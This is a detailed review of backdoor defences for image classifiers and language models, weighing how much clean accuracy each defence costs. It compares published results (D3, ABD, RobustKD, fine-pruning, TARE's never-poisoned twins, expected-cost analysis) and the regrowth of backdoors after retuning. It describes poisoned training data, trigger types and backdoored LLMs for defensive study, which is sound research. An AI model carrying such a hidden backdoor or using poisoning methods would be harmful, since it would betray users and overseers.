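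The argument also allows for directions in which the backdoor loss doesn't rise at all, and an attacker can try to create them. Wei and colleagues tested three backdoors trained to sit in flat regions of the loss. At the strongest setting, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 21 to 82%, while D3 reduced it to below 3%.

They also compared the defences on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 5% of the training set as clean data. The table covers five of their seven attacks.

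| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Largest accuracy loss | Highest remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 96.4% | – | 99.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.1% | 51.3% | 0.3 points | 99.3% |
| ANP | 91.8% | 26.7% | 0.6 points | 84.9% |
| I-BAU | 87.8% | 25.8% | 8.8 points | 50.5% |
| D3 | 92.3% | 0.5% | 1.2 points | 1.3% |

Fine-pruning barely reduced accuracy here, but it left two of the five backdoors working about 99% of the time. I-BAU reduced accuracy much more and was also unreliable. Against a backdoor with a smooth, low-frequency trigger, it lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, and the attack still succeeded 45% of the time.

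D3's results don't fit well with the view that removing a backdoor must reduce accuracy, since it had the lowest attack success and the highest average accuracy. The average somewhat overstates how well D3 preserves accuracy, because two of the attacks had left their models at about 91%, and D3 raised those models by more than 2 points each. On the other three attacks, it lost between 0.6 and 1.2 points. It also did well with computer-generated pictures in place of real ones, losing at most another half a point.

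D3 reduced accuracy more on a harder task. Wei and colleagues applied it to a larger network, a vision transformer, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They doubled the share of clean data to 10%. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.8 points, which they call a "necessary concession". For five of the six backdoors, attack success fell from over 99% to 4.5% or less. The sixth backdoor barely worked before the defence, succeeding only 3.8% of the time, but D3 still lowered that model's accuracy by 2.7 points.

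Some of the loss in accuracy was probably unnecessary. Against the BadNets trigger, a variant of fine-tuning called FT-SAM lost 0.7 points of accuracy and left attack success at 0.9%, while D3 lost 2.3 points and left it at 0.3%. Against the blended trigger, FT-SAM lost 0.4 points and left attack success at 12.4%, while D3 lost 2.2 points and left it at 4.5%. SAU, a method that also trains against invented triggers, lost 7.7 points and left attack success at 6.5%, so it lost more accuracy than D3 and was less effective at removing the backdoor.

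### Distillation without the original data

A developer who distils a teacher may have none of its training data, especially if the data consists of medical records or faces. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, studied methods that use substitute pictures. Some of these methods train a generator to produce pictures on which the teacher and the student disagree most:

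maximise over the generated pictures: KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

A picture containing the trigger fits this goal well, because the teacher gives the attacker's answer and the student does not yet. The generator can therefore produce something like the trigger by itself. Hong and colleagues tested ten backdoors and found that distillation on 10,000 clean pictures passed on none of them. Three methods that do not use the original data each passed on between three and eight, with success rates above 90%.

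Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD), has two stages. The first copies the teacher and shuffles the channels in the copy's last layers. This usually changes the answer to an ordinary picture, which depends on many channels, but often leaves the attacker's answer to a trigger unchanged, because that depends on only a few. ABD discourages the generator from making pictures whose answers stay the same after shuffling, or gives such pictures less weight if they come from elsewhere. The second stage, near the end of training, searches for a small pattern that changes the student's answers as much as possible and trains the student to ignore it, much as I-BAU does.

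The table compares students with and without ABD. Its first row averages all ten backdoors, and the others show one each.

| Dataset and substitute pictures | Trigger | Clean accuracy, without and with ABD | Attack success, without and with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generated | Average of ten | 78.3% → 72.3% | 48.3% → 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated at higher quality | Watermark | 89.1% → 79.8% | 99.0% → 8.0% |
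| CIFAR-10, generated at higher quality | Square | 88.3% → 83.2% | 95.9% → 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, patches of one large picture | Watermark | 82.3% → 62.3% | 100% → 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10, patches of one large picture | Grid | 79.8% → 78.2% | 99.6% → 14.5% |
| GTSRB, generated | Grid | 87.0% → 78.4% | 99.5% → 13.0% |

The loss in accuracy ranged from 1.6 to 20 points and did not correspond to the security gained. Four of the ten backdoors in the first row had hardly passed to the student, with success rates between 0 and 17.5%. ABD lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points for those four and 5.2 points for the six that had passed on more strongly. In the worst of the four cases, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.7%, even though the attack had succeeded only 0.3% of the time.

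Hong and colleagues write that there is "no free lunch" for removing backdoors and call the fall in accuracy "the essential cost". They argue that without data like the teacher's own, a defender can hardly tell which features serve the ordinary task and which serve the backdoor. In line with this, students distilled on real clean pictures, with no special defence, averaged 75.5% accuracy and 5.5% attack success, better than ABD on both. Much of the accuracy lost with ABD is thus due to the lack of data, and a developer who can get suitable clean pictures may avoid that loss.

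If the first stage of ABD looks promising, the developer must also choose whether to stop there or go on to the second for more security. Hong and colleagues suggest asking the "user", meaning whoever is distilling the model, whether the added security is worth the lost accuracy. In their own experiments, they instead used a 5% threshold on the accuracy drop.

### Correcting what the teacher passes on

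Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, assume that the developer has some clean pictures and wants to train a smaller model (the student) from a larger one (the teacher). In one of their tests, the student had 12% as many parameters as the teacher. They used feature distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's internal activity, and tested two backdoors designed to survive the transfer from teacher to student.

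They noticed that this internal activity varied at least 30% more in backdoored models than in clean ones. Their method, RobustKD, adds a correction to the teacher's activity at each layer and adjusts it to minimise

loss = CE + variance of the corrected activity

The student then learns from the corrected activity. When Chen and colleagues minimised the variance alone, they removed more of the backdoor but usually lost about 6 points of accuracy, and 8 in the worst case. Adding the CE term recovers some of that accuracy but removes less of the backdoor.

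The next table shows averages over both attacks and over two or four pairs of teacher and student.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary distillation and RobustKD | Attack success, ordinary distillation and RobustKD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% → 78.2% | 84.9% → 5.4% |
| GTSRB | 99.8% → 98.0% | 84.4% → 5.7% |
| Flower-17 | 92.6% → 88.4% | 77.2% → 5.3% |
| ImageNet | 83.8% → 82.2% | 52.0% → 7.1% |

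Chen and colleagues give the average loss as 3% in one place and about 4% in another, but the average calculated from the accuracies behind the table is 2.5 points. They also list a second set of results for ordinary distillation with the same models and attacks, apparently from separate runs. Compared with those results, RobustKD loses 1.2 points on average and nothing on GTSRB. The largest loss, 4 points on Flower-17, amounts to about seven pictures in a test set of 170.

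A more serious problem is how the defender chooses the strength of RobustKD's correction. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, she tracks both accuracy and attack success and stops when neither changes any more. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success, so she might end up with a worse balance between the two than the published one. The method also works only for feature distillation, and Chen and colleagues say it would need extending to protect a student that learns from the teacher's scores.

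### A model that fine-pruning made useless

The accuracy losses described so far came from image classifiers, which choose one label from a list. *Follow My Eyes* (Romero, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in models that predict a scanpath, the sequence of points a person looks at while searching a scene for an object such as a fork. Headsets can use these predictions to draw in full detail only the part of a scene that the wearer is about to look at.

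One of their backdoors inserts extra pauses into the predicted search, so that it seems to take longer. They measured utility as the similarity between predicted and real human scanpaths, including their timing. A clean model scored 0.451. They set the lowest usable score at 0.403, the score of the next-best prediction model. This floor is sensible because a developer whose cleaned model falls below it would do better to switch to the other model.

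The defender had 1,081 clean examples, 5% of the training set. The ranges cover three kinds of trigger: a white patch in the picture, an invisible character in the text, and both together.

| Defence | Utility (floor 0.403) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.436–0.441 | 87–95% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.427–0.433 | 70–92% |
| NAD | 0.439–0.445 | 22–82% |
| Contrastive training | 0.377–0.384 | 66–94% |
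| Fine-pruning | 0.197–0.269 | 0.7–8% |

Only fine-pruning stopped the attack, and it roughly halved the model's utility. NAD preserved utility and reduced the success rate of white-patch attacks to 22%, compared with about 5% for a clean model, but more than three quarters of the attacks using the other triggers still worked. Contrastive training, which teaches the model to tell correct scanpaths from invented wrong ones, reduced utility below the floor and left most attacks working.

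A second backdoor made the model search for a knife instead of the requested object. Fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 55–61% to 0.4–17%, but the share of ordinary searches in which the model found the right object also fell, from 81–84% to 67–69%.

These are the strongest results for the view that removal lowers accuracy, but they come from one pruning setting. Romero and colleagues removed 40% of the eligible neurons, a rate they had chosen in tests on a different, simpler backdoor. A lower rate might have partly weakened the backdoor while keeping the model above the floor. The small clean dataset may also have made it hard to repair the model after pruning. On a second dataset, the extra-pause attack still worked after fine-pruning 27% of the time with the text trigger and 37% with the combined one, so even heavy pruning doesn't always remove the backdoor.

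### How evaluators choose the tolerance

Whether a defence fails can depend on how much accuracy loss the researchers allow. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 5%, and held two other defences to the same limit. They limited fine-tuning to five passes over the data, because with enough passes it amounts to retraining and "trivially succeeds". Within the 5% limit, their attacks still succeeded between 44% and 100% of the time after pruning. They conclude that no defence they tested removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

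The evaluators chose this limit themselves, and its significance depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. One of their models classified blood cells with 98% accuracy, so a loss of 5 points would raise its mistakes from 2 to 7 in every 100. Another classified skin lesions with 73% accuracy, and the same loss would raise its mistakes from 27 to 32. A hospital might reject the first loss and accept the second, or accept a larger one if it had reason to fear an attack. The backdoor itself had lowered one tissue classifier's accuracy from 93% to 84%, a larger drop than the evaluators allowed any defence to cause.

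A scoring formula can set a tolerance without anyone stating it. Wei and colleagues rank defences by a measure called the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The falls in accuracy and attack success are both fractions between 0 and 1, and the formula counts a rise in either as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that lowers accuracy by 10 points and attack success by 20 points ranks higher, at 0.55. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, this second defence would cause about 1,000 extra mistakes for each attempted attack and stop only one attack in five. The formula gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of attack success, whatever the model is used for and however rare attacks are.

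### Paying for a guarantee

All the methods above have been tested against particular attacks. A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee against any attack of limited size, but it lowers accuracy much more.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote on every input. A poisoned picture goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 30 of 50 models vote for "stop sign" and 10 vote for the runner-up, the lead is 20. Each changed vote can narrow that lead by at most 2, so nine poisoned pictures can't change the result, whatever trigger they contain.

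Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With the data split into 50 parts, the vote was right on about 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas a single network trained on the whole set usually exceeds 90%. The method did provide a guarantee against nine poisoned training pictures for at least half of the test pictures. But the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 pictures.

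Such a defence has to be applied during training, so an upstream developer can use it but someone who downloads a finished model can't. A downstream developer could split her own fine-tuning data in the same way, which would limit the effect of poison in that data. But if all 50 models start from the same backdoored original, the backdoor may control all 50 votes.

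## What the published accuracy losses measure

Some researchers think removing a backdoor barely reduces accuracy and others think a loss is unavoidable, but both groups argue from published accuracy losses. Those losses depend not only on the defence but also on how hard the test pictures are, how well the backdoored model worked beforehand and how much clean data the defender had.

### What defence papers report

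Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all of them from nine leading AI and security conferences. Only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80% report attack success rate. Clean accuracy may not always apply, because some of the papers propose detectors, which flag suspicious inputs or models without changing the model. Even so, many of the papers report how often the defence stops an attack but not how it affects ordinary inputs.

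Most of the papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor. Reporting on this has improved somewhat over the years, although Abad and colleagues call much of the newer information vague.

The choice of test images is another weakness. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is much closer to what a company would train on.

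### The same defences on harder pictures

Abad and colleagues then ran a selection of defences themselves, with default settings, on four kinds of network and against five attacks. About 2,800 runs finished, which took more than 170 days of computing.

The trade-off between accuracy and security got worse as the images got harder to classify. On MNIST, the best defence kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, NAD did best overall. Convolutional networks defended with NAD had an accuracy of roughly 65 to 75%, compared with 76% for networks that were neither attacked nor defended. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. On ImageNet, every defence except one either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

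Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, keeping accuracy between 66 and 80% and attack success at about 1% or less. However, it picks out a clean subset of a suspect training set before training begins. A developer who downloads a finished model rarely has that training set, so Metasift is of little use to her.

Abad and colleagues also applied the defences to models with no backdoor. The table gives average clean accuracy over the four kinds of network.

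| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | ImageNet, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

NAD lowered the accuracy of a harmless CIFAR-100 model by about 12 points, and I-BAU lowered it by about 40. On ImageNet, accuracy after NAD was no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. These losses are approximate because the averages cover only the runs that finished. One detector, BadExpert, seems to raise CIFAR-100 accuracy to 82.4%, probably because its average leaves out some of the weaker networks.

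The default settings probably explain some of the accuracy loss. Metasift copes with ImageNet but reduces CIFAR-100 accuracy to 12.6%, which is hard to explain otherwise. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. A developer who tuned NAD for ImageNet would presumably keep more accuracy, but she would not have the trigger, so she could not check whether the backdoor was still there.

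In ten runs of one experiment, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, while attack success varied widely for more than half of them. An accuracy figure from a single run is therefore usually more reliable than the attack success rate reported with it.

Published losses can understate the damage a defence does, because the backdoor may already have lowered the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one common network (ResNet-18) scored 76.9% without an attack but averaged 68.5% with a BadNets backdoor. Another (VGG-19) fell from 72.4% to 51.7% under WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. A defence that retrains such a model may restore some of the lost accuracy. If a paper compares only the accuracy before and after the defence, that gain hides some of the damage the defence does.

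### Running the defence on a never-poisoned twin

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applies each backdoor defence it tests to a backdoored model and to its never-poisoned twin, a model trained by the same recipe and with the same random seed but without the poison. The accuracy the twin loses is the tare, by analogy with the weight of an empty container, which a scale can subtract to show the weight of the contents.

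Xu and colleagues' models come from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public toolkit and leaderboard that many defence papers use. *BackdoorBench* concludes that most defences weaken backdoors without a large decline in clean accuracy. Its software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues' twins were trained on up to ten poisoned pictures out of 50,000. They used a twin only if the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. Twins trained on no poisoned pictures gave tares within 0.35 points of those from the lightly poisoned twins.

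If A stands for clean accuracy,

reported cost = A(backdoored model) − A(backdoored model after the defence)

tare = A(twin) − A(twin after the defence)

reported cost = tare + interaction

The interaction is whatever the defence costs a backdoored model beyond what it costs the twin, and it can be negative. (The full equation has one more term, for papers that measure the loss from some other starting model, but here it is zero.)

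Xu and colleagues trained 11 pairs of models on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor. The averages below are calculated from their figures for two of the defences.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.6% | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.7% | 93.6% | 88.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 1.01 points and its harmless twin's by only 0.13, a difference of 0.88 points. Someone who fine-tunes a harmless model as a precaution loses much less accuracy than the published figure.

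I-BAU shows the opposite pattern. The reported loss is 3.85 points, but the twin lost 5.70, which gives an interaction of −1.85. I-BAU took both models down to about 88%, and the twin lost more because it started higher, with no earlier damage from an attack. The negative interaction therefore doesn't mean that a backdoor protects a model's accuracy.

Across seven defences, the average reported accuracy loss was 2.34 points, and the average tare (the loss on a twin model without a backdoor) was 1.98. Most of the average loss would therefore have occurred without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues left ABL out of these averages because its twins lost 33 points on average. In Abad and colleagues' tests, ABL did not reduce the accuracy of harmless models. The contradiction shows how much can depend on how a defence is set up, though neither paper explains it.

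The argument that removing a backdoor must reduce accuracy, because the backdoor and the model's ordinary task share weights, fits some defences better than others. I-BAU and SAU reduce accuracy more in the twin, which has no backdoor, than in the backdoored model, so sharing weights with a backdoor can't be the reason for their losses. The argument fits fine-tuning, NAD and ANP better, because more than half of the reported accuracy loss appeared only in backdoored models.

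Xu and colleagues don't attribute the remaining 0.36 points of the average to removing the backdoor. One reason is that the 95% confidence interval, −0.26 to 0.98, includes zero. Another is that the poisoning had already lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by 2.06 points. After the defences, those models were on average 2.42 points less accurate than the defended twins, so the defences had not restored the accuracy lost to poisoning.

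Xu and colleagues tested how much of a low starting accuracy a defence repairs by itself by lowering the accuracy of clean models in two ways. The defences repaired much of the damage in models trained with 1% of the labels wrong, but most of the deficit remained in models trained on fewer pictures. Xu and colleagues then used each result to correct the BadNets figures. Removal accounted for 64% of the reported accuracy loss under one correction and −3% under the other, compared with 15% uncorrected. The accuracy loss due to removal alone is therefore unknown. The tare avoids this problem because it is measured directly on a model with nothing to remove.

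A researcher who poisons a model can easily train an otherwise identical clean one, but a developer who downloads the poisoned model can't. If the developer has another clean model with the same design and training recipe, she could estimate the accuracy loss by running the defence on that. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this estimate was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average, which is good enough to detect a loss of several points but not one as small as 0.13.

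*TARE* is a single preprint, and its main results cover small image models, most of them built with one toolkit. Xu and colleagues also report that several of their preregistered predictions failed. In one comparison, the same fine-tuning settings left attack success at 1.5% on BackdoorBench's models and at 37% on models they had trained themselves with a similar BadNets trigger. They could not identify the cause of the difference. A pair of published numbers for a defence may therefore not hold for a model trained differently.

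### Defences that seemed to improve accuracy

Some papers report that removing a backdoor makes the model more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced part of this effect to a training setting.

Training usually starts with large steps and ends with small ones, which let the weights settle. For three of its 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction in step size after 100 passes over the data, but training ends after 100 passes, so the reduction never happens. The attacks' original code uses the same schedule but trains for 600 to 1,000 passes, so the step size does shrink.

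The resulting models are under-trained, so fine-tuning them in effect completes their training. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the training schedule. The table shows the average tare, the accuracy the twin lost, for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. Negative values mean the twin became more accurate.

| Training recipe | Does the step size fall? | Twin's accuracy before | Average tare |
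|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | No | 91.5% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet, corrected | Yes | 94.2% | 0.78 points |
| BadNets, as supplied | Yes | 93.7% | 0.50 points |
| BadNets, altered | No | 91.1% | −2.08 points |

The apparent gain varied with the schedule, regardless of which attack's recipe produced the twin. Fine-tuning does help a developer who receives an under-trained model, but it would help her just as much if the model had no backdoor.

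Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss were based on these under-trained models. One of the two, on a method called TSBD, reports that average accuracy rose from 91.34% before the defence to 91.70% after it. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the supplied schedule but fell by 2.59 points with the corrected one.

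The same setting may explain why D3, the distance-based method, seemed to raise accuracy in two of its CIFAR-10 tests. Wei and colleagues took their backdoored models from BackdoorBench, and their attacks included WaNet and Input-Aware. D3's losses of 0.6 to 1.2 points on the other attacks are probably a better guide to how much it reduces accuracy.

WaNet is also a weak test because in 3 of 11 training runs, the attack succeeded only 37 to 75% of the time before any defence was applied. Someone who tests a defence on a single WaNet model may be measuring the accuracy lost in removing a backdoor that only partly works.

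### How much clean data the defender has

Xu and colleagues also varied how much trusted clean data the defender had, from 1% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. In this test, fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels and then retrained the network. Both tare columns show the accuracy loss in models that were never poisoned.

| Clean-data budget | Fine-pruning, tare | Fine-tuning, tare | Backdoored models that fine-tuning cleaned |
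|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 pictures) | 3.79 points | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 0.97 points | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 points | 1.06 points | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 points | 0.72 points | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 points | −0.08 points | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removed the backdoor in nearly every model, however much data it was given, but accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The pruning was the same each time, but with more images the network could relearn more of what it had lost.

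Models fine-tuned on 1% of the data kept their accuracy, but they also kept their backdoors, because the fine-tuning changed them very little. Xu and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the data, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps.

The original papers on fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and Neural Cleanse (a method that reconstructs the trigger) report losses between 0.2 and 3.6 points for their own defences. Changing the budget alone produces almost this entire range in models without a backdoor. The budget is 1% for ANP, 5% for NAD and 10% for Neural Cleanse, and the fine-pruning paper doesn't state its size. Comparing the papers' losses makes little sense without adjusting for these differences.

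The effect is larger with heavier pruning. When Xu and colleagues removed 60% of a clean network and retrained it, accuracy fell by 27.8 points with 1% of the data and by 1.1 points with all of it. This may help explain why fine-pruning roughly halved the utility of the scanpath models that Romero and colleagues tested. A clean scanpath model might have lost about as much utility after such heavy pruning and retraining on so little data.

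### A rating that sets an exchange rate

Researchers often combine accuracy and attack success into the defence effectiveness rating. Wei and colleagues rank defences by it, as described in the last section, and BackdoorBench uses it too. Researchers calculate the rating by subtracting the fall in clean accuracy from the fall in attack success, adding 1 and halving the result.

Suppose three defences each lower attack success from 95% to 5%. The first loses 3 points of clean accuracy and scores 0.935. The second leaves accuracy unchanged and scores 0.95. The third gains 3 points and also scores 0.95, because the formula treats a gain in accuracy as no change.

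The rating leaves out accuracy gains, which can be a sign that the model was under-trained to begin with. Xu and colleagues calculated ratings for five defences from BackdoorBench's public results. The formula left out a gain in 13 of 15 cases involving the under-trained models and in none of 25 cases involving properly trained, undamaged ones.

Giving accuracy and attack success equal weight in the rating is a value judgement, not a mathematical requirement. That judgement matters more when researchers use the rating to configure a defence as well as to summarise results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) sets its method to the operating point with the highest rating, to balance the "competing objectives", so the equal weighting determines how the defence behaves. *PBP* (2024) applies the same rating to malware detectors, where the formula treats two kinds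 of ordinary mistake as equally bad: blocking a harmless program and letting a malicious one through.

Choosing settings by this rating requires the attack success rate, which a real defender doesn't have. BackdoorBench also uses it, setting ANP's pruning threshold to the value that leaves the lowest attack success on the test set within a limit on lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that doesn't use attack success. The accuracy a never-poisoned model lost to ANP then rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points with the BadNets recipe and from 1.78 to 6.79 points with WaNet's. A developer who uses ANP without the trigger should expect a loss closer to the higher figures.

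### The expected cost when the backdoor is uncertain

A developer usually doesn't know whether the model she has downloaded contains a backdoor. If p is the probability that it does, Xu and colleagues give the expected accuracy cost of a defence as

expected cost = (1 − p) · tare + p · reported cost

Benchmarks give only the reported accuracy loss, which is the right figure when the developer is certain that the model has a backdoor (p = 1). The table compares that figure with the expected accuracy loss at p = 1% for the CIFAR-10 models with the BadNets recipe.

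| Defence | Expected cost at p = 1% | Cost if a backdoor is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.14 points | 1.01 points |
| NAD | 0.35 points | 2.10 points |
| Fine-pruning | 1.04 points | −0.22 points |
| SAU | 2.69 points | 1.39 points |
| I-BAU | 5.68 points | 3.85 points |

The expected accuracy loss is 0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 1.01 = 0.14 for fine-tuning and 0.99 × 5.70 + 0.01 × 3.85 = 5.68 for I-BAU. For a model that is probably harmless, I-BAU therefore loses about 40 times as much accuracy as fine-tuning, compared with about four times as much in the published figures.

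The ranking of defences can also change with p, the probability that the model has a backdoor. Fine-pruning looks best for a model that certainly has one, since it slightly raises accuracy, but at p = 1% its expected accuracy loss is about seven times that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the lower expected loss whenever p is below about 43%. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals with BadNets, but they looked for them only after their planned test had failed, and no reversal was statistically significant with WaNet or the blended trigger.

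Nobody has a good estimate of p for published models, but the formula is useful without one. If p is small, the expected accuracy loss is close to the tare. Raising p from 0.1% to 5% changes the expected loss from 0.13 to 0.17 points for fine-tuning and from 5.70 to 5.61 for I-BAU. A developer deciding whether to clean every model she downloads therefore needs the tare, which most defence papers don't report. She also has to consider the harm that a successful attack would do, because the formula covers only accuracy.

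Repairing only the models that look suspicious can reduce the expected accuracy loss. Neural Cleanse does this, so a model loses no accuracy unless the detector flags it. But in the BadNets tests, the detector wrongly flagged 5 of 11 twins, which lost an average of 2.71 points when repaired, and it missed the backdoor in 3 of 11 poisoned models.

### Language models

There is far less evidence on how much accuracy these defences take from a language model that has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran a small test, which they call exploratory and base no claims on. They gave eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B a backdoor triggered by a rare word, trained a twin of each without the backdoor, and applied fine-tuning and fine-pruning to all of them. Where the defences removed the backdoor, MMLU scores fell by an average of 11.5 points. The twins lost about 10 points, so here too most of the loss was unrelated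 to the backdoor.

Those losses are much larger than the ones in the papers on planting a second backdoor. Lin and colleagues' cleaned models even gained about half a point on the same exam. The difference may come more from the method than from the type of model. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning preserved accuracy but left most backdoors working in Llama and Qwen. Xu and colleagues tried 17 settings on one of their Qwen models, and the smallest loss among those that removed the backdoor was 5.43 points. The six settings with smaller losses left attack success between 44 and 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning may be a poor way to remove backdoors from large language models, since settings that preserve accuracy also tend to leave the backdoor working.

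More clean data didn't clearly help. Xu and colleagues varied the defender's data from 250 to 4,000 examples, and the twin lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points, with no trend. They used only one pair of models for this test and some training runs were unstable, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with more careful training.

The loss also depends on which language model the developer starts from. After 40 steps of fine-tuning, Mistral-7B had lost 33.7 points on MMLU, compared with 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Mistral was also the only model that lost utility when Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors that caused harmful compliance. A developer could test the model again after the first 40 steps of a defence, before continuing. This would reveal a large loss like Mistral's but not a difference of a few points.

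Researchers can separate the effect of a backdoor from the effect of fine-tuning, much as Xu and colleagues do for defences. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares backdoored language models with a control model fine-tuned on clean data, using three standard tests (Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC). This comparison measures the attack's effect on utility. To measure a defence's effect, someone would have to apply the defence to both the backdoored models and the control.

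On MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a model chooses among given answers, and it may still choose well after its writing has become worse, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that a defence did no harm to a model whose users mostly read its written answers. Iwahana and colleagues instead had GPT-4o grade written answers, and Mistral's score fell by 11%. A grading model makes errors, but this method tests the kind of output that users see.

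### Typical costs by setting

The table lists accuracy losses from this section and the previous two, in percentage points unless noted. The rows come from different attacks, models and tests, so small differences between them mean little. A dash marks a figure missing from the source.

For small image classifiers with about 5% clean data, most of the accuracy losses range from almost nothing to about 6 points. Losses are larger when the defender lacks suitable data or uses settings meant for another task. Few rows give the loss for never-poisoned models, which is the figure a developer needs if she has no particular reason to suspect the model.

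| Setting | Defence | Cost to a backdoored model | Cost to a never-poisoned model | Attack success afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% clean data | Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5% or less | Xu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 5% clean data | I-BAU | 3.9 | 5.7 | 5% or less | Xu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 1% clean data | Fine-pruning | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5% or less in 9 of 10 models | Xu and colleagues |
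| CIFAR-10, all training data | Fine-pruning | About 0 | 0.3 | 5% or less | Xu and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, vision transformer | D3 | 1.8–2.8 | – | 4.5% or less for five of six backdoors | Wei and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, default settings | NAD | – | About 12 | 21–33% | Abad and colleagues |
| ImageNet, default settings | NAD | – | About 69 (model ruined) | 43–50% | Abad and colleagues |
| Distillation with clean pictures | RobustKD | 1.6–4.2 | – | 5–7% | Chen and colleagues |
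| Distillation with generated CIFAR-10 pictures | ABD | 6.0 | – | 10% | Hong and colleagues |
| Scanpath prediction, 5% clean data | Fine-pruning | About half the utility score | – | 1–8% | Romero and colleagues |
| Text classifiers, poisoned data available | BeDKD | None, or a gain of up to 1.9 | 0.9–1.4 | 1–2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Locphylax | About 0 | – | 0–9% | Lin and colleagues |
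| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU score | Fine-tuning and fine-pruning | 11.5 | About 10 | 5% or less in 14 of 16 runs | Xu and colleagues |

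## Whether the accuracy given up buys lasting security

Alongside these accuracy losses, researchers report attack success rates measured right after the defence, using a trigger they already know. A developer who gives up 2 points of accuracy also wants the backdoor not to return when somebody trains the model further, and wants the defence to work on triggers she doesn't know about.

### Backdoors that return after a little more training

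Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether cleaned models stay clean. They gave each image classifier one of four backdoors, removed it with one of five published defences, and then fine-tuned the cleaned model for five more passes over a small dataset. On CIFAR-10 this dataset had 1,000 pictures. Depending on the attack, 1 to 10 of them carried the trigger and the attacker's label.

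Any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned pictures, so the test needed controls. Min and colleagues applied the same retuning to a model that had never been backdoored, and used too few poisoned pictures for it to learn much. They also tried exact purification, which trains the backdoored model on pictures that carry the real trigger but have correct labels. Only someone who knows the trigger can do this.

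The table shows averages over the four attacks on CIFAR-10. PAM is the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, and FST is an earlier method by four of the same researchers. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | Clean accuracy before retuning | Attack success before retuning | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 94.6% | 99.1% | – |
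| Never poisoned | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
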